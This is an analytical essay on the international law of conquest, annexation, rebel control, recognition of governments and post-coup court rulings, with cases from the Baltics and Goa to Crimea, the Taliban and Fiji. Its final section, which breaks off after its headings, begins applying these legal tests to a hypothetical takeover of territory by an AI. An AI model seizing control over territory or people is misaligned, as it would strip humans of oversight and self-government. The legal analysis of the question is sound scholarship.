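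The United States condemned the Soviet takeover of the Baltic states on 23 July 1940 and froze their assets. It continued to accredit diplomats from the former Baltic governments for the next fifty years. Other states were less consistent. Sweden recognised the annexation, and Australia did so for about a year in the 1970s. Britain accepted Soviet control in fact but not in law, yet in the late 1960s it used Baltic gold held in London to settle British claims against the Soviet Union. It replaced the gold in 1992.

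The Baltic states regained control only as the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, so non-recognition did not free them. But it affected their legal status afterwards. They resumed their place as the states of 1940 and did not present themselves as new ones. Estonia and Latvia restored citizenship to people who had held it in 1940 and to their descendants, so hundreds of thousands of people who had arrived under Soviet rule, or whose parents had, did not automatically become citizens. The case is strong evidence that title can survive half a century without control. It also shows that restoring the earlier state can harm people who settled there in the meantime and their children.

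#### Goa, 1961

Portugal had ruled Goa, on India's west coast, since 1510. Indian troops took it in less than two days in December 1961. India told the Security Council that its action could not be aggression, because Portugal held the land only "by right of conquest" and the 1960 declaration on colonialism had made Portugal's position even more unlawful. Western states replied that the argument would destroy Article 2(4). A draft resolution calling on India to withdraw won seven of the eleven votes, but the Soviet Union vetoed it.

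In 1969 India's Supreme Court had to decide whether Goa was still occupied territory. Father Monteiro, a priest who had kept his Portuguese nationality, relied on the Geneva Conventions to challenge his conviction for staying without a permit. The Court ruled against him, holding that Article 47 of the Fourth Convention covered only premature annexations, made while the outcome of a war was uncertain, and that India's annexation of Goa was a true one that had ended the occupation. This reasoning follows Oppenheim's older doctrine of subjugation and is hard to reconcile with Article 47, which refers to "any" annexation.

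A better argument for India's title is that Portugal had no right to keep a colony against the wishes of its people, although nobody held a vote on whether Goans wanted to join India. Portugal removed most of the doubt about India's title in 1974, thirteen years after the invasion. Its dictatorship had fallen, and the new government freely signed a treaty recognising Indian sovereignty, with effect from the dates when India had incorporated the territories. Brunk and Hakimi note that the claimed right to retake colonised land by force lost support after 1970 and has largely disappeared.

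#### Kuwait, 1990

Iraq overran Kuwait on 2 August 1990, set up a puppet government and announced a merger of the two countries on 8 August. The next day the Security Council decided that the annexation had "no legal validity". Iraq ordered foreign embassies in Kuwait City to close, claiming that the city was no longer a national capital, and several governments refused. An American-led coalition expelled the Iraqi army in February 1991.

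Under the old conditions for conquest, Iraq had a respectable claim to Kuwait in the autumn of 1990. It held the whole country and had formally annexed it, the Kuwaiti government was in exile, and no ally began a major campaign to free Kuwait until January 1991. Yet almost no government treated Kuwait as Iraqi territory. Kuwait is therefore the clearest example of the new rule working, though it may not be typical. Its oil mattered to the United States, which was then unusually free to act, and Brunk and Hakimi describe how Washington's interests coincided with those of non-aligned states that wanted the rule for their own protection.

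#### Crimea and four more Ukrainian regions

Russian soldiers without insignia seized Crimea at the end of February 2014. Russia annexed the peninsula on 18 March, two days after a disputed referendum. It argued that local officials had invited it and that Crimeans had exercised self-determination, and did not claim a right of conquest. Japan had similarly claimed that Manchukuo was the free choice of its inhabitants. The General Assembly called on states not to recognise the change in Crimea's status, by 100 votes to 11 with 58 abstentions.

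On 30 September 2022 Russia announced the annexation of the Donetsk, Luhansk, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia regions after holding referendums under occupation, as it had in Crimea. The General Assembly condemned the annexations by 143 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions, a wider margin than in its vote on Crimea. Russia did not fully control the four regions when it annexed them, and within six weeks its army had withdrawn from the city of Kherson, which Russian law now treated as part of Russia. These annexations would have been invalid even under the law of 1912, because Ukraine's army was still fighting. Crimea is the more important test of the modern rule, since Russia held it securely for years and still acquired no title.

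#### The ICJ's findings in 2024

In its July 2024 opinion, the ICJ found that Israel's policies amounted to annexation of large parts of the Palestinian territory, although Israel's parliament has not passed a law annexing the whole West Bank. The court cited the settlements and their roads, the exploitation of natural resources, the proclamation of Jerusalem as Israel's capital, and the application of Israeli law throughout East Jerusalem and to a large extent in the West Bank.

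Brunk and Hakimi are more hesitant on this point. They define annexation as taking the land of a state or of a territory on the UN's list of colonies, and Palestine was arguably neither in 1967. The ICJ avoided this problem by asking whether the occupier was absorbing occupied land, without first deciding which state, if any, the land belonged to. That approach seems preferable. Otherwise, an occupier could lawfully annex a territory just because its people did not yet have a state.

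Under the old doctrine, annexation turned control into ownership. The Court instead held that Israel's attempt to acquire sovereignty, together with its denial of Palestinian self-determination, had made its continued presence unlawful, and that Israel must end that presence as rapidly as possible. An occupation can be lawful if it results from self-defence, but Israel's security concerns could not justify acquiring land by force.

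### Whether conquest declined

Hathaway and Shapiro tried to measure the ban's effect by comparing territorial changes before the Pact with those after 1948, using the academic Correlates of War database. They found about one conquest every ten months between 1816 and 1928, with an average of about 295,000 square kilometres conquered a year. After 1948 they found about one every four years, and the average fell to about 15,000 square kilometres a year. A state's chance of losing territory to conquest in a given year fell from 1.33 per cent to 0.17 per cent.

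The fall in conquest is real, but it is difficult to attribute to the 1928 Pact. According to Mulder's essay in Humanity, the same database records conquests of about 6 million square kilometres in the 1870s, nearly 9 million in the 1880s and over 7 million in the 1890s. These decades of colonial expansion account for roughly two thirds of all the land in the "before" period. The rate had already fallen steeply by the 1920s. Mulder examined the 21 transfers and exchanges of territory between March 1921 and April 1928 and found that only two involved force, covering about 2,850 square kilometres. His list omits Ibn Saud's conquest of the Kingdom of Hejaz in 1924 and 1925, so he understates how much land was taken by force in those years. He thinks the League deserves at least as much credit for the decline as the Pact.

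Hathaway and Shapiro can reply that what happened to the conquests of the 1930s and 1940s matters more. Germany, Italy and Japan lost nearly everything they had taken, whereas earlier victors usually kept their gains. The figures also have a problem. As Mulder describes the comparison, it covers conquests that other states accepted, so the count will fall when governments stop recognising conquests, even if armies go on taking land.

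The political scientist Dan Altman counted attempts at conquest, whether or not anyone recognised the result. In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), he confirms that attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but finds that attempts to seize parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had reported. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then occupied a large area. Later attackers more often seized a small area first and tried to avoid a war, increasingly choosing places with few people and no garrison. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his book *Taking Territory*, his data now cover 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024, and these small seizures have become the main form of conquest.

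Political scientists call such a seizure a *fait accompli*. The attacker takes the territory before anyone can respond, and the victim must then accept the loss or risk a war to reverse it. The attacker may misjudge the response, as Argentina did when it took the Falkland Islands in April 1982 and lost them to a British task force in June. Angé (2026), in *Before It's Too Late*, observes that lawyers have given the concept little attention. The ICJ did use it in 2004, when it warned that Israel's wall in the West Bank could create a *fait accompli* that might become permanent and amount to annexation. Angé applies the concept to settlements, where the change may come through many steps, each too small to provoke a response.

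Altman concludes that conquest has declined because states have become wary of starting wars, though they remain willing to move borders. If he is right, the legal ban did less to change behaviour than its supporters believe. His evidence is stronger on small seizures than on large ones, because it is hard to know how many governments would have annexed whole countries if they could have obtained title. Either way, his finding does not affect the rule that a state gains no title to territory by seizing it, whether it storms a capital or takes an empty island without firing a shot.

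### Whether the ban is eroding

Brunk and Hakimi argue that the ban on annexation is separate from the ban on force and more important than most lawyers realise. It gives states settled borders, removes an old motive for war and protects people from being transferred to a foreign ruler. Treating it as a mere consequence of Article 2(4) leaves room for annexation after a lawful war, or by pressure that may not count as force, such as some cyber operations.

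They found signs that the ban was eroding well before 2022. In March 2019 the United States recognised Israeli sovereignty over the Golan Heights, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu explained the principle as "When you start wars of aggression, you lose territory". The 1970 Declaration had rejected this exception. In December 2020 the United States recognised Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony whose people have never had the vote on their future that the ICJ called for in 1975. More than two dozen Arab and African states opened consulates there before the recognition or soon after it.

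Brunk and Hakimi think Russia's invasion weakened the ban further, despite the large votes against the invasion. Governments and scholars mostly condemned "aggression" in general terms, and few singled out the attempt to take title to territory. China, long a defender of territorial integrity, declined to condemn Russia, and some Chinese scholars described sovereignty as one of twelve principles to be balanced. Many developing countries stayed out of the dispute. Because American power had helped to protect borders since 1945, Brunk and Hakimi fear that states opposed to American dominance will let the ban weaken along with that dominance.

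Critics object that setting Russia's war apart because of its annexations treats it as worse than Western wars. Alejandro Chehtman argues that calling it different in kind implies that the 2003 invasion of Iraq deserved less condemnation. Imseis also finds the claimed difference hard to take seriously. The objection is fair as a point about blame, since an invasion without annexation can kill just as many people. But the legal difference remains. The United States never claimed to own Iraq, so its departure left no dispute about the border. Russia still claims the city of Kherson after withdrawing from it, and its claim to the rest of the Kherson region would also outlast a withdrawal.

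The votes and sanctions are a better reply. Rules often survive violations, and 143 governments specifically rejected the 2022 annexations. Brunk and Hakimi accept that most states still support the ban but worry that few will accept the sacrifices needed to enforce it. The recognitions of 2019 and 2020 seem to be stronger evidence for their case than Russia's conduct, because a rule that depends on outsiders withholding recognition is threatened more when those outsiders change their minds than when another state breaks it.

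### Recognition as a bargaining point in 2025 and 2026

Russia has made recognition of its annexations a condition of peace. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, accepted in late 2024 that his army might be unable to retake all the lost land but said that Ukraine would not legally cede it. *All's Well That Ends Well?* (Kepczynska and Zolyniak, 2025) explains that a ceasefire without such a cession would leave the land occupied. The fighting would stop along a line, Russia would keep its duties as occupier, and title would remain with Ukraine.

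American proposals came close to the limits of the non-recognition duty. In April 2025 news organisations reported that the United States had offered to recognise Crimea as legally Russian, which would have reversed a policy that Washington had expressly modelled on its treatment of the Baltic states. Under a 28-point plan that became public in November 2025, the United States and others would have recognised Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk as "de facto Russian". If the phrase only means that Russia controls these territories, it is compatible with the 1970 wording, but a promise never to dispute that control would be much harder to reconcile with that wording.

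Ukraine's signature on a peace treaty would not necessarily make a cession of territory valid, because Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which voids treaties procured by unlawful force, also covers peace treaties. Andrea Logan, a US Navy lawyer writing in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2025), concludes that only concessions made without coercion and unrelated to the armed conflict can be valid. She admits that talks may stall if Russia will not negotiate on that basis. Her second condition seems too strict, since Article 52 voids only agreements procured by unlawful force, and a state could later freely settle a dispute that began with a war, as Portugal did over Goa. But a cession signed while Russia was bombarding Ukrainian cities would almost certainly be void.

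Kepczynska and Zolyniak raise the possibility that the Security Council might call on states to recognise new lines of control. They expect that many governments would refuse and that this could cause a crisis for the Charter.

Elsewhere, toleration of forcible acquisition has grown more than formal recognition of it. In October 2025 the Security Council backed negotiations based on Morocco's plan for Western Sahara and described autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty as potentially the most feasible outcome. It still called for a solution that provided for self-determination, so Morocco gained a favourable starting point for negotiations but not title to the territory. That month, an Israeli bill to annex the West Bank passed a preliminary vote by 25 to 24, although President Trump had said he would not allow annexation.

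Trump has wanted to acquire Greenland from Denmark. In January 2025 he declined to rule out force, and in January 2026, after threatening tariffs on European countries that opposed him, he said that he would not use it. A free sale approved by the Greenlanders would be lawful, but a sale obtained by threatening invasion would be void under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The law is less clear on a sale obtained by threatening tariffs, because the conference that drafted the Convention left economic pressure out of Article 52 and condemned it only in a separate declaration.

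### Control without an expiry date

Under the old law, a conqueror gained title once the conquest was complete, but present law gives no title to land taken by force, however long the conqueror holds it. Turkey has kept troops in northern Cyprus since 1974, and Israel has held the Golan since 1967, but neither can acquire title that way. Azerbaijan lost Nagorno-Karabakh and the surrounding districts to Armenian forces in the early 1990s, but it was still the sovereign when it retook the last of that land in 2023. Its sovereignty is a separate question from how it retook the land and from the flight of the Armenian population.

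Title can still change if someone entitled to give it up does so freely, as Portugal did in its treaty on Goa. A genuine vote by the people of a colony could have the same effect. The date of the transfer depends on consent, not on how long or how firmly the occupier has held the land. Russia has controlled Crimea since March 2014 but has not acquired title to it.

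## When rebels or coup-makers count as the government

Suppose Aravian rebels take Tarn without Belmark's help. They drive out the officials, appoint a governor and collect taxes, much as an invader would. But during the war they owe the residents fewer duties than an invader would, and if they win the whole country they can become its lawful government. International law bans conquest but has no general rule against revolution, so it leaves each state to punish its own rebels.

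### Why a rebel army is not an occupier

Ferraro's three conditions for occupation refer to a state's armed forces in foreign territory, and the ICRC's *How is the term “armed conflict” defined in international humanitarian law?* (2024) restates them in the same terms. Rebels in their own country are neither a state's armed forces nor in foreign territory. If a foreign state controls them, that state is the occupier.

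Mačák (2014), in *Internationalized Armed Conflicts in International Law*, explains that occupation law assumes a three-way relationship between an occupier, an ousted power and an occupied population. In a civil war, both sides claim the same land and people, so it is hard to say whose territory either side has entered. The duty to keep existing laws in force also suits civil wars badly, because it assumes that the occupier will eventually leave, while rebels usually fight to change the laws.

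Early occupation law was less strict about this. In 1863, during the American Civil War, the Union government issued a code of war drafted by Francis Lieber. Mačák reads the code as allowing occupation law to apply to territory that rebels held, although Lieber cared more about wars between states and disliked having to add a section on civil war. The later codes, from the Brussels Declaration to the Hague Regulations, dealt only with states.

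A government can still bring rebels under the law of war between states by recognising them as belligerents, but this has been very rare since 1945. The First Additional Protocol of 1977 also extends that law to peoples fighting colonial domination, alien occupation or a racist regime, but the movement representing them must first file a formal declaration. Switzerland, the treaty's depositary, first accepted such a declaration in June 2015, from the Polisario Front, which seeks independence for Western Sahara.

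### When violence becomes an internal war

Rebels have duties under the law for internal wars, but only once the fighting counts as a war. Since a 1995 ICTY decision in the *Tadić* case, lawyers have tested this by asking whether the armed group is organised and the violence is sufficiently intense.

Signs of organisation include a command structure, a headquarters, control of some territory, a supply of weapons and recruits, and the ability to negotiate a ceasefire and keep it. No single sign is essential. In *Limaj* (2005), an ICTY trial chamber found that the Kosovo Liberation Army was organised enough by the end of May 1998, although it worked partly underground. It had a general staff, zone commanders and written regulations, and its representatives dealt with foreign diplomats.

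Courts judge intensity by factors such as the number and length of the clashes, the weapons used, the casualties and how many civilians have fled. There is no minimum duration, but the ICRC thinks it extremely unlikely that a single use of force would be enough.

A coup can succeed without an armed conflict. In July 2023 the presidential guard in Niger detained President Mohamed Bazoum, and the army command sided with the guard the next day. There was very little fighting, so Niger got a new ruler without a war in the legal sense. The tests for an internal war measure fighting and don't show whether a seizure of power has succeeded.

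Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, which sets minimum standards of humane treatment, applies to any conflict that passes both tests. The Second Additional Protocol, also of 1977, has fuller rules for a smaller set of conflicts. Under Article 1(1), it applies only when a state's armed forces are fighting an armed group on the territory of a state that has joined the Protocol, so it does not cover a war between two rebel groups. The armed group must also be under responsible command and have "such control over a part of its territory" that it can carry out sustained and concerted military operations and implement the Protocol.

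Under the general test, control of territory is only evidence that a group is organised, but the Protocol requires it. This is because a group is expected under the Protocol to look after detainees and the wounded and to provide for children's education, and fighters who move camp every night can do little of this. The Protocol does not specify how much land a group must hold or for how long, though the ICRC says that the territory should be outside government control.

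This is a lower standard than effective control in occupation law, because it requires the ability to fight and to apply the Protocol, not to govern. Rebels might hold a mountain district securely enough to launch offensives from it while the government still paid the teachers there. Meeting the standard also gives rebels no political standing. Article 3 says that applying the article does not change the parties' legal status, so the government can still try captured rebels for treason.

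### Whether rebels should have an occupier's duties

The ICRC's *204 million people live in areas controlled or contested by armed groups* (2025) estimates that 74 million people live under the full control of armed groups and another 130 million live in contested areas.

*The legal regime protecting persons living in territory*, a post on Armed Groups and International Law, describes how the law protects people under an armed group's control. The group may not murder, pillage or sentence anyone without a fair trial. But the law for internal wars has no rules on keeping public order, collecting taxes or making laws, all of which the Hague Regulations cover for an occupier. If rebel police in Tarn arrest a burglar, it is disputed whether the law of war applies to the arrest. On a narrow view it doesn't, because ordinary policing has too little connection to the conflict. The post argues that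 it does, since the rebels have power over the burglar only because of the war. That seems the better view, but it still leaves the rebels without rules on how to run a police force.

Human rights treaties bind only states, so it is unclear whether human rights law can fill the gap. UN bodies have repeatedly called on armed groups to respect human rights but have not settled whether the groups have a legal duty to do so. The ICRC works on the premise that human rights responsibilities "may be recognized de facto" where a group has stable control and can act like a state authority.

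The simplest argument for going further is that civilians face much the same problems in international and civil wars, as the ICRC's online casebook points out. An occupier must agree to relief schemes if the population lacks supplies. In a civil war, however, the Second Additional Protocol makes relief subject to the consent of the state concerned, and many governments insist on this even for areas they no longer control. A government may therefore be able to block food deliveries to territory it has lost. In July 2014 the Security Council had to authorise aid convoys into rebel-held Syria without the government's consent. *Territorial control by armed groups and the regulation of access* proposes applying the relief rules for occupied territory to land that armed groups control.

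States resist mainly because they fear giving rebels status. During negotiations on the Second Additional Protocol in the 1970s, Zaire's delegate argued that only a sovereign state could have legal personality (the capacity to hold rights and duties under international law), and that treating rebels as having it would put them "on the same footing" as the state. The drafters removed every reference to "parties to the conflict" and rewrote the duties without naming who owed them. Mačák replies that somebody must still owe those duties, and that it can only be the people fighting.

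Another objection is that rebels could not carry out an occupier's duties. Mačák points out that some armed groups have had more resources than some states, and that many of the duties are prohibitions, which take few resources to obey. He also compares the objection to the Russian jurist Fyodor Martens's dismissal of the idea that Turks or Chinese could observe the laws of war. The comparison is a little unfair, since Martens's view was a prejudice, whereas small guerrilla bands do lack hospitals. But the objection loses most of its force if the duties require only what is feasible, as many of them already do.

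The states' worry about status is harder to answer, because occupation law gives powers as well as duties. An occupier may intern civilians for security reasons and try them in its military courts. No government is likely to accept that rebels may lawfully intern its supporters. The law could give rebels the duties without the powers, but they could hardly keep order without some authority to arrest people. Mačák argues for the extension only in conflicts that have acquired an international element, such as foreign intervention or the break-up of a state.

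Governments often negotiate with such groups without deciding their legal status. The HD Centre (2021), a mediation organisation, describes a "de facto grey zone status" that results from these negotiations, between that of a state and that of an unrecognised rebel group.

### How other states identify a government

If the rebels take Aravia's capital as well, other states have to decide whose ambassadors to receive and whose signature binds Aravia. No general treaty sets out a test. Under the traditional test of effective control, the new authorities must control most of the country and seem likely to keep control of it. The British foreign secretary, Herbert Morrison, stated the test in roughly these terms in 1951. Britain had recognised the Communist government of China on this basis in January 1950, three months after Mao Zedong proclaimed it. The United States kept recognising the defeated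 Nationalists, who had fled to Taiwan, until 1979.

#### The Tinoco arbitration

The leading decision on effective control concerned the government of Federico Tinoco in Costa Rica. Tinoco, the minister of war, overthrew the elected president in January 1917, held an election and introduced a new constitution. After he left the country in August 1919, the restored government passed a law cancelling many of his government's contracts, including an oil concession to a British-owned company and dealings with the Royal Bank of Canada. Britain took up the claims of the company and the bank, although it had never recognised Tinoco's government.

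William Howard Taft, the Chief Justice of the United States, decided the case as sole arbitrator in October 1923. Costa Rica argued that Tinoco's regime had never been its government because he had seized power in breach of the constitution. Taft held that the regime was the government whatever its origins, because Tinoco had governed the whole country peacefully for about two years, with no rival administration and no serious disorder until near the end.

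Costa Rica also relied on the fact that Britain and the United States had refused to recognise Tinoco. Taft accepted that non-recognition is usually evidence that a regime lacks control. But President Woodrow Wilson had refused recognition because he disapproved of how Tinoco came to power, and other governments had followed his lead. Their refusals were therefore poor evidence of who was running Costa Rica.

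Britain won on the principle that an effective government can bind its country, but lost most of what it had asked for. Such a government must still follow its own rules for doing so, and the oil concession was invalid under Tinoco's own constitution because only one chamber of the legislature had approved it. The bank could not recover its money as a debt of the state because it had known that the money was going to Tinoco and his brother as the regime collapsed.

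The award is less helpful in the first weeks after a coup, when a foreign ministry has to guess whether the new rulers will last. Taft was judging a period of rule that had already ended.

#### Asking for legitimacy as well

Wilson's policy belonged to a tradition of judging governments by how they came to power. Carlos Tobar, a former foreign minister of Ecuador, proposed in 1907 that states refuse to recognise governments that took power by revolution until free elections had confirmed them. The Central American republics wrote a version of this into treaties in 1907 and 1923. When General Maximiliano Hernández Martínez took power in El Salvador in December 1931, neighbouring states and the United States withheld recognition. He stayed in office, and they recognised his government in 1934.

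Haiti is the best example of a test of legitimacy working. The army overthrew President Jean-Bertrand Aristide in September 1991, but his representatives kept Haiti's seat at the United Nations. He returned in October 1994, after the Security Council had authorised force and American troops had landed. In Venezuela, by contrast, more than fifty governments recognised the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as interim president from 2019, while Nicolás Maduro kept control of the army and the ministries. Recognition gave Guaidó a claim to Venezuelan gold in London but no power in Caracas, and the opposition ended his interim government in January 2023. It seems that a test of legitimacy can preserve an ousted government's legal status but cannot return it to office by itself.

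Some states have tried to avoid choosing which governments to recognize. Mexico announced in 1930 that it would stop making declarations of recognition, which its foreign minister, Genaro Estrada, considered insulting to other countries. Britain did the same in 1980, leaving English judges to decide for themselves who governed a country. In *Republic of Somalia v. Woodhouse Drake & Carey* (1992), a self-described interim government in Mogadishu claimed the proceeds of a cargo of rice that Somalia had bought before its state collapsed. The judge asked whether the claimants were the constitutional government, how much of the country they administered and how stably, and what dealings Britain had with them. He gave only marginal weight to recognition by other states. The claimants controlled little beyond part of the capital, and their claim failed.

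### The Taliban since August 2021

The Taliban would pass Morrison's test easily. The Week's *Afghanistan five years on* (2026) reports that they have consolidated control of the country, weakened the local branch of Islamic State and raised enough in taxes and customs duties to keep the state running after most foreign aid stopped. No rival administration operates inside Afghanistan.

Only Russia has formally recognised the Taliban government, in July 2025. China, the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan have also accepted Taliban envoys at ambassadorial level, but without formally recognising the government, according to a November report by the Indian news agency IANS, *Taliban admin yet to gain global recognition, except from Russia* (2026). Qatar and Belarus have sent ambassadors who presented their credentials in Kabul.

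Most governments cite human rights as their reason for not recognizing the Taliban, above all its treatment of women and girls, whom it has barred from secondary and higher education. The same governments still deal with the Taliban because of trade, security and migration, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Five years on, Taliban broadens diplomatic ties* describes. Germany, for example, has reportedly approved visas for four more Taliban diplomats, though its officials insist that such technical cooperation is not recognition, according to Ariana News' *Germany reportedly approves visas for four new Afghan diplomats* (2026).

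On Taft's reasoning, refusing to recognize the Taliban because of girls' schooling is very weak evidence about who governs Afghanistan. States are using recognition to reward conduct, and there is little sign that this has changed the Taliban's behavior. The Washington Institute's *Five Years of Taliban Diplomacy* concludes that the Taliban have learned they can gain substantial international benefits without making concessions on security or human rights. It still describes Afghanistan's seat at the United Nations as a source of leverage.

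In November 2026 the Taliban were still demanding Afghanistan's UN seat for their own nominee, according to Ariana News' *Afghanistan marks 80 years of UN membership amid ongoing dispute over representation* (2026). Diplomats of the fallen republic still hold the seat because the General Assembly has put off a decision each year. *A System Working* (Andisha, 2026) presents the Taliban's exclusion as a success for the UN, but Nasir Andisha is an ambassador whom the republic appointed, so he is hardly a neutral judge. The exclusion does, however, have a precedent from the Taliban's first period in power, from 1996 to 2001, when they controlled most of the country but only three states recognised them and the previous government kept the seat.

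Non-recognition also affects Afghan money abroad. In February 2023 a federal judge in New York refused to let families of victims of the 11 September 2001 attacks collect their judgments against the Taliban from about $3.5 billion of the Afghan central bank's reserves. He reasoned in part that this would mean treating the Taliban as Afghanistan's government, a decision that belongs to the president. As with the Ethiopian emperor's telegraph money, the result depended on a foreign government's policy and had little to do with who controlled the country.

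### How courts decide after a coup

Judges inside the country have a more awkward task, because the constitution that gave them their authority may no longer be in force. Many have turned to the account of revolution in Kelsen's *General Theory of Law and State* (1945).

Kelsen argued that each legal rule is valid because a higher rule authorises it. A parking fine depends on a by-law, the by-law on a statute and the statute on the constitution. The constitution may depend on an earlier one, but the chain ends at a first constitution that no rule authorises. Lawyers presuppose that people ought to obey it, and Kelsen called this presupposition the basic norm.

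A revolution, in his sense, replaces the constitution in a way that the old constitution did not allow. If people generally obey the new order, lawyers presuppose a new basic norm in place of the old one. Old statutes on contracts or murder may continue, but their validity now comes from the new order. If the attempt fails, the same acts are treason under the old order. The legal result depends only on whether the new order takes effect, not on how many people took part.

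#### Pakistan, 1958

On 7 October 1958, President Iskander Mirza annulled Pakistan's two-year-old constitution, declared martial law, and put General Ayub Khan in charge of enforcing it. The Supreme Court was about to hear *State v. Dosso*. A council of tribal elders had convicted Dosso of murder under a colonial-era regulation, and a lower court had quashed the conviction because the procedure violated the constitution's guarantee of equality.

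Chief Justice Muhammad Munir ruled for the state on 27 October. Citing Kelsen, he held that a successful coup is a recognised legal method of changing a constitution and that the test is whether the change is effective. The old constitution's guarantee of equality was no longer in force, so Dosso could not rely on it.

Mirza's new order was twenty days old when the Supreme Court upheld it in *Dosso*. That same night, Ayub forced Mirza out and took the presidency. In 1972 the Court overruled *Dosso* in *Asma Jilani v. Government of the Punjab* and called Ayub's successor, General Yahya Khan, a usurper. Yahya had already lost power in December 1971.

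#### Rhodesia, 1968

Ian Smith's white minority government in Southern Rhodesia, a self-governing British colony, declared independence on 11 November 1965. Britain dismissed the ministers and passed a law stating that only the British Parliament could legislate for the colony. Smith's government ignored the law and continued to run the country.

Daniel Madzimbamuto was being held under emergency powers that Smith's parliament had renewed, and his wife challenged the renewal. The Rhodesian judges mostly accepted that the regime had effective control and upheld much of what it did, though in 1968 a majority of the appeal court declined to call it the lawful government. She appealed to the Privy Council in London, which Britain still considered the colony's highest court.

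In *Madzimbamuto v. Lardner-Burke*, the Privy Council ruled for Madzimbamuto in July 1968. Lord Reid distinguished *Dosso* without rejecting its result, because nobody in Pakistan was still contesting the change of government. In Rhodesia the lawful sovereign was trying to regain control, and a court could not hold that the usurper had replaced it while that attempt continued. One judge dissented, arguing that courts should uphold acts needed for the ordinary running of the country.

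The ruling did not free Madzimbamuto. That September the Rhodesian appeal court held that Smith's government had become lawful because Britain's sanctions were not going to bring it down. That prediction stood for eleven years, until Smith's successors handed power back to a British governor in December 1979.

Lord Reid's test resembles the old rule that conquest is not firm while the war continues. It shares that rule's weakness of leaving unclear how serious the attempt at recovery must be. Britain had ruled out using force, and its claim rested on sanctions.

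#### Grenada, 1985

Maurice Bishop's New Jewel Movement overthrew the government of Grenada in March 1979, suspended the constitution and set up its own courts. In October 1983 a rival faction of the movement killed Bishop, and American troops invaded six days later. The courts remained in place after both events. The people accused of Bishop's murder, several of whom had helped lead the 1979 revolution, then argued that the court trying them was illegal because that revolution had created it.

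In *Mitchell v. Director of Public Prosecutions*, Justice J. O. F. Haynes, president of the Court of Appeal, thought that effectiveness alone was too low a standard. He set four conditions for a revolutionary government to become lawful:

- The revolution has succeeded, in that the government is firmly established administratively and has no rival.
- Its rule is effective, in that people by and large obey it.
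- They obey because they accept and support the government, and not merely from fear or coercion.
- The regime does not appear to be oppressive and undemocratic.

Haynes was not satisfied that Bishop's government had met all four conditions, although it had ruled for more than four years. The Court let the trial go ahead under the doctrine of necessity, which can temporarily validate an unlawful act. The act had to protect a vital function of the state in circumstances the constitution did not provide for, when no other reasonable course was available. It could not go further than necessary, impair citizens' constitutional rights, or serve only to strengthen the revolution. Grenada needed a working criminal court, so the existing one could continue until the country restored its constitutional court.

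### Whether these tests reward force

Under a pure test of effectiveness, a coup's legality depends only on whether it succeeds, and a successful plotter can then appoint the judges. Kelsen could answer that he was only describing how lawyers think once a revolution is over. That is a fair defence of Kelsen, but not of Chief Justice Munir. Judges are among the officials whose obedience makes a new order effective, so when Pakistan's Supreme Court announced after twenty days that the coup had succeeded, its ruling helped make that true.

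A stronger defence is that people need law whoever is in power. If nothing a usurper does is valid, couples who married under the regime are unmarried and people who bought houses under it have no title to them. But courts can protect these people without declaring the regime lawful. In *Texas v. White* (1869), the United States Supreme Court accepted the ordinary acts of the Confederate state governments, such as those regulating marriage and property, and treated acts in support of the rebellion as void. The necessity doctrine in *Mitchell* works in a similar way. Courts therefore have much less reason to declare a usurper's regime lawful, as Munir did.

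Haynes's last two conditions reduce the reward for using force, but they are difficult to apply. A judge cannot easily tell whether people support a government that imprisons its critics, and many governments that came to power lawfully would fail the fourth condition.

Fiji's Court of Appeal set out a more workable version of the test in *Republic of Fiji v. Prasad* (2001). The military had announced the end of the constitution during a coup in 2000 and installed a civilian government. The court required that government to prove that it was firmly in control and that the people had acquiesced. After nine months it could not prove acquiescence, so the court held that the constitution was still in force. The government did not recall the ousted parliament, but it held elections later in 2001. In April 2009 the same court ruled that the government formed after another coup was unlawful. The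 next day the president abolished the constitution and dismissed every judge.

So a court can sometimes stop coup-makers from staying in power, if they want legal approval enough to accept losing. Otherwise, a ruling against them has little immediate effect, though it may matter later, when someone has to decide which of their acts to uphold.

### A new government or a new state

Smith's declaration in Rhodesia was both a revolution and a secession, and the law uses different tests for the two. The usual starting point for statehood is Article 1 of the Montevideo Convention of 1933, which lists four criteria:

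- a permanent population;
- a defined territory;
- a government;
- the capacity to enter into relations with other states.

A coup changes the government, the third item on this list, but the state remains the same. Afghanistan joined the United Nations in November 1946 and has remained a member through a monarchy, communist rule, a republic and two periods of Taliban rule. Nobody questions its membership, and the present dispute is about who may speak for it. Afghanistan's treaties also continue to bind it. In September 2024 Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands announced that they would hold it to the UN convention on women's rights, which an earlier government had joined, and added that this did not mean recognising the Taliban.

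Lawyers tend to require more of separatists than of rebels seeking to govern an existing state, because separatists have to create a new state at the expense of an existing one. Finland declared independence from Russia in December 1917 and then fought a civil war. In 1920 a committee of jurists advising the League of Nations concluded that Finland did not become a state until it had a stable political organisation and its authorities could assert themselves throughout the country without foreign troops. On that view, neither the declaration of independence nor early recognition by other states settled the date of statehood.

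Even full control may not be enough. Rhodesia had a population, borders and a working government, and it could deal with other countries. But no state recognised it, and the Security Council told states not to, because a small minority had seized independence to keep the majority from power. Somaliland has governed itself since it broke away from Somalia in 1991, with its own currency and elections, yet no UN member recognised it until Israel did in December 2025. Somalia, by contrast, remained a state even while it had no effective government.

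The difference also determines who is responsible for conduct during the war. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, if rebels become the government, their earlier conduct counts as the state's. If they establish a new state, that new state is responsible for it. The acts of rebels who lose are generally not attributable to the state. Afghanistan is therefore, in principle, responsible both for what the republic's army did before August 2021 and for the Taliban's attacks on that army and on Afghan civilians.

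## The tests applied to a takeover by an AI

In every takeover discussed so far, a state or an organised group of people seized control. No AI now holds territory, so applying the tests to one requires hypothetical cases. The results depend first on whether the AI acts for a state, for an armed group or for nobody.

### An AI that acts for a state or an armed group

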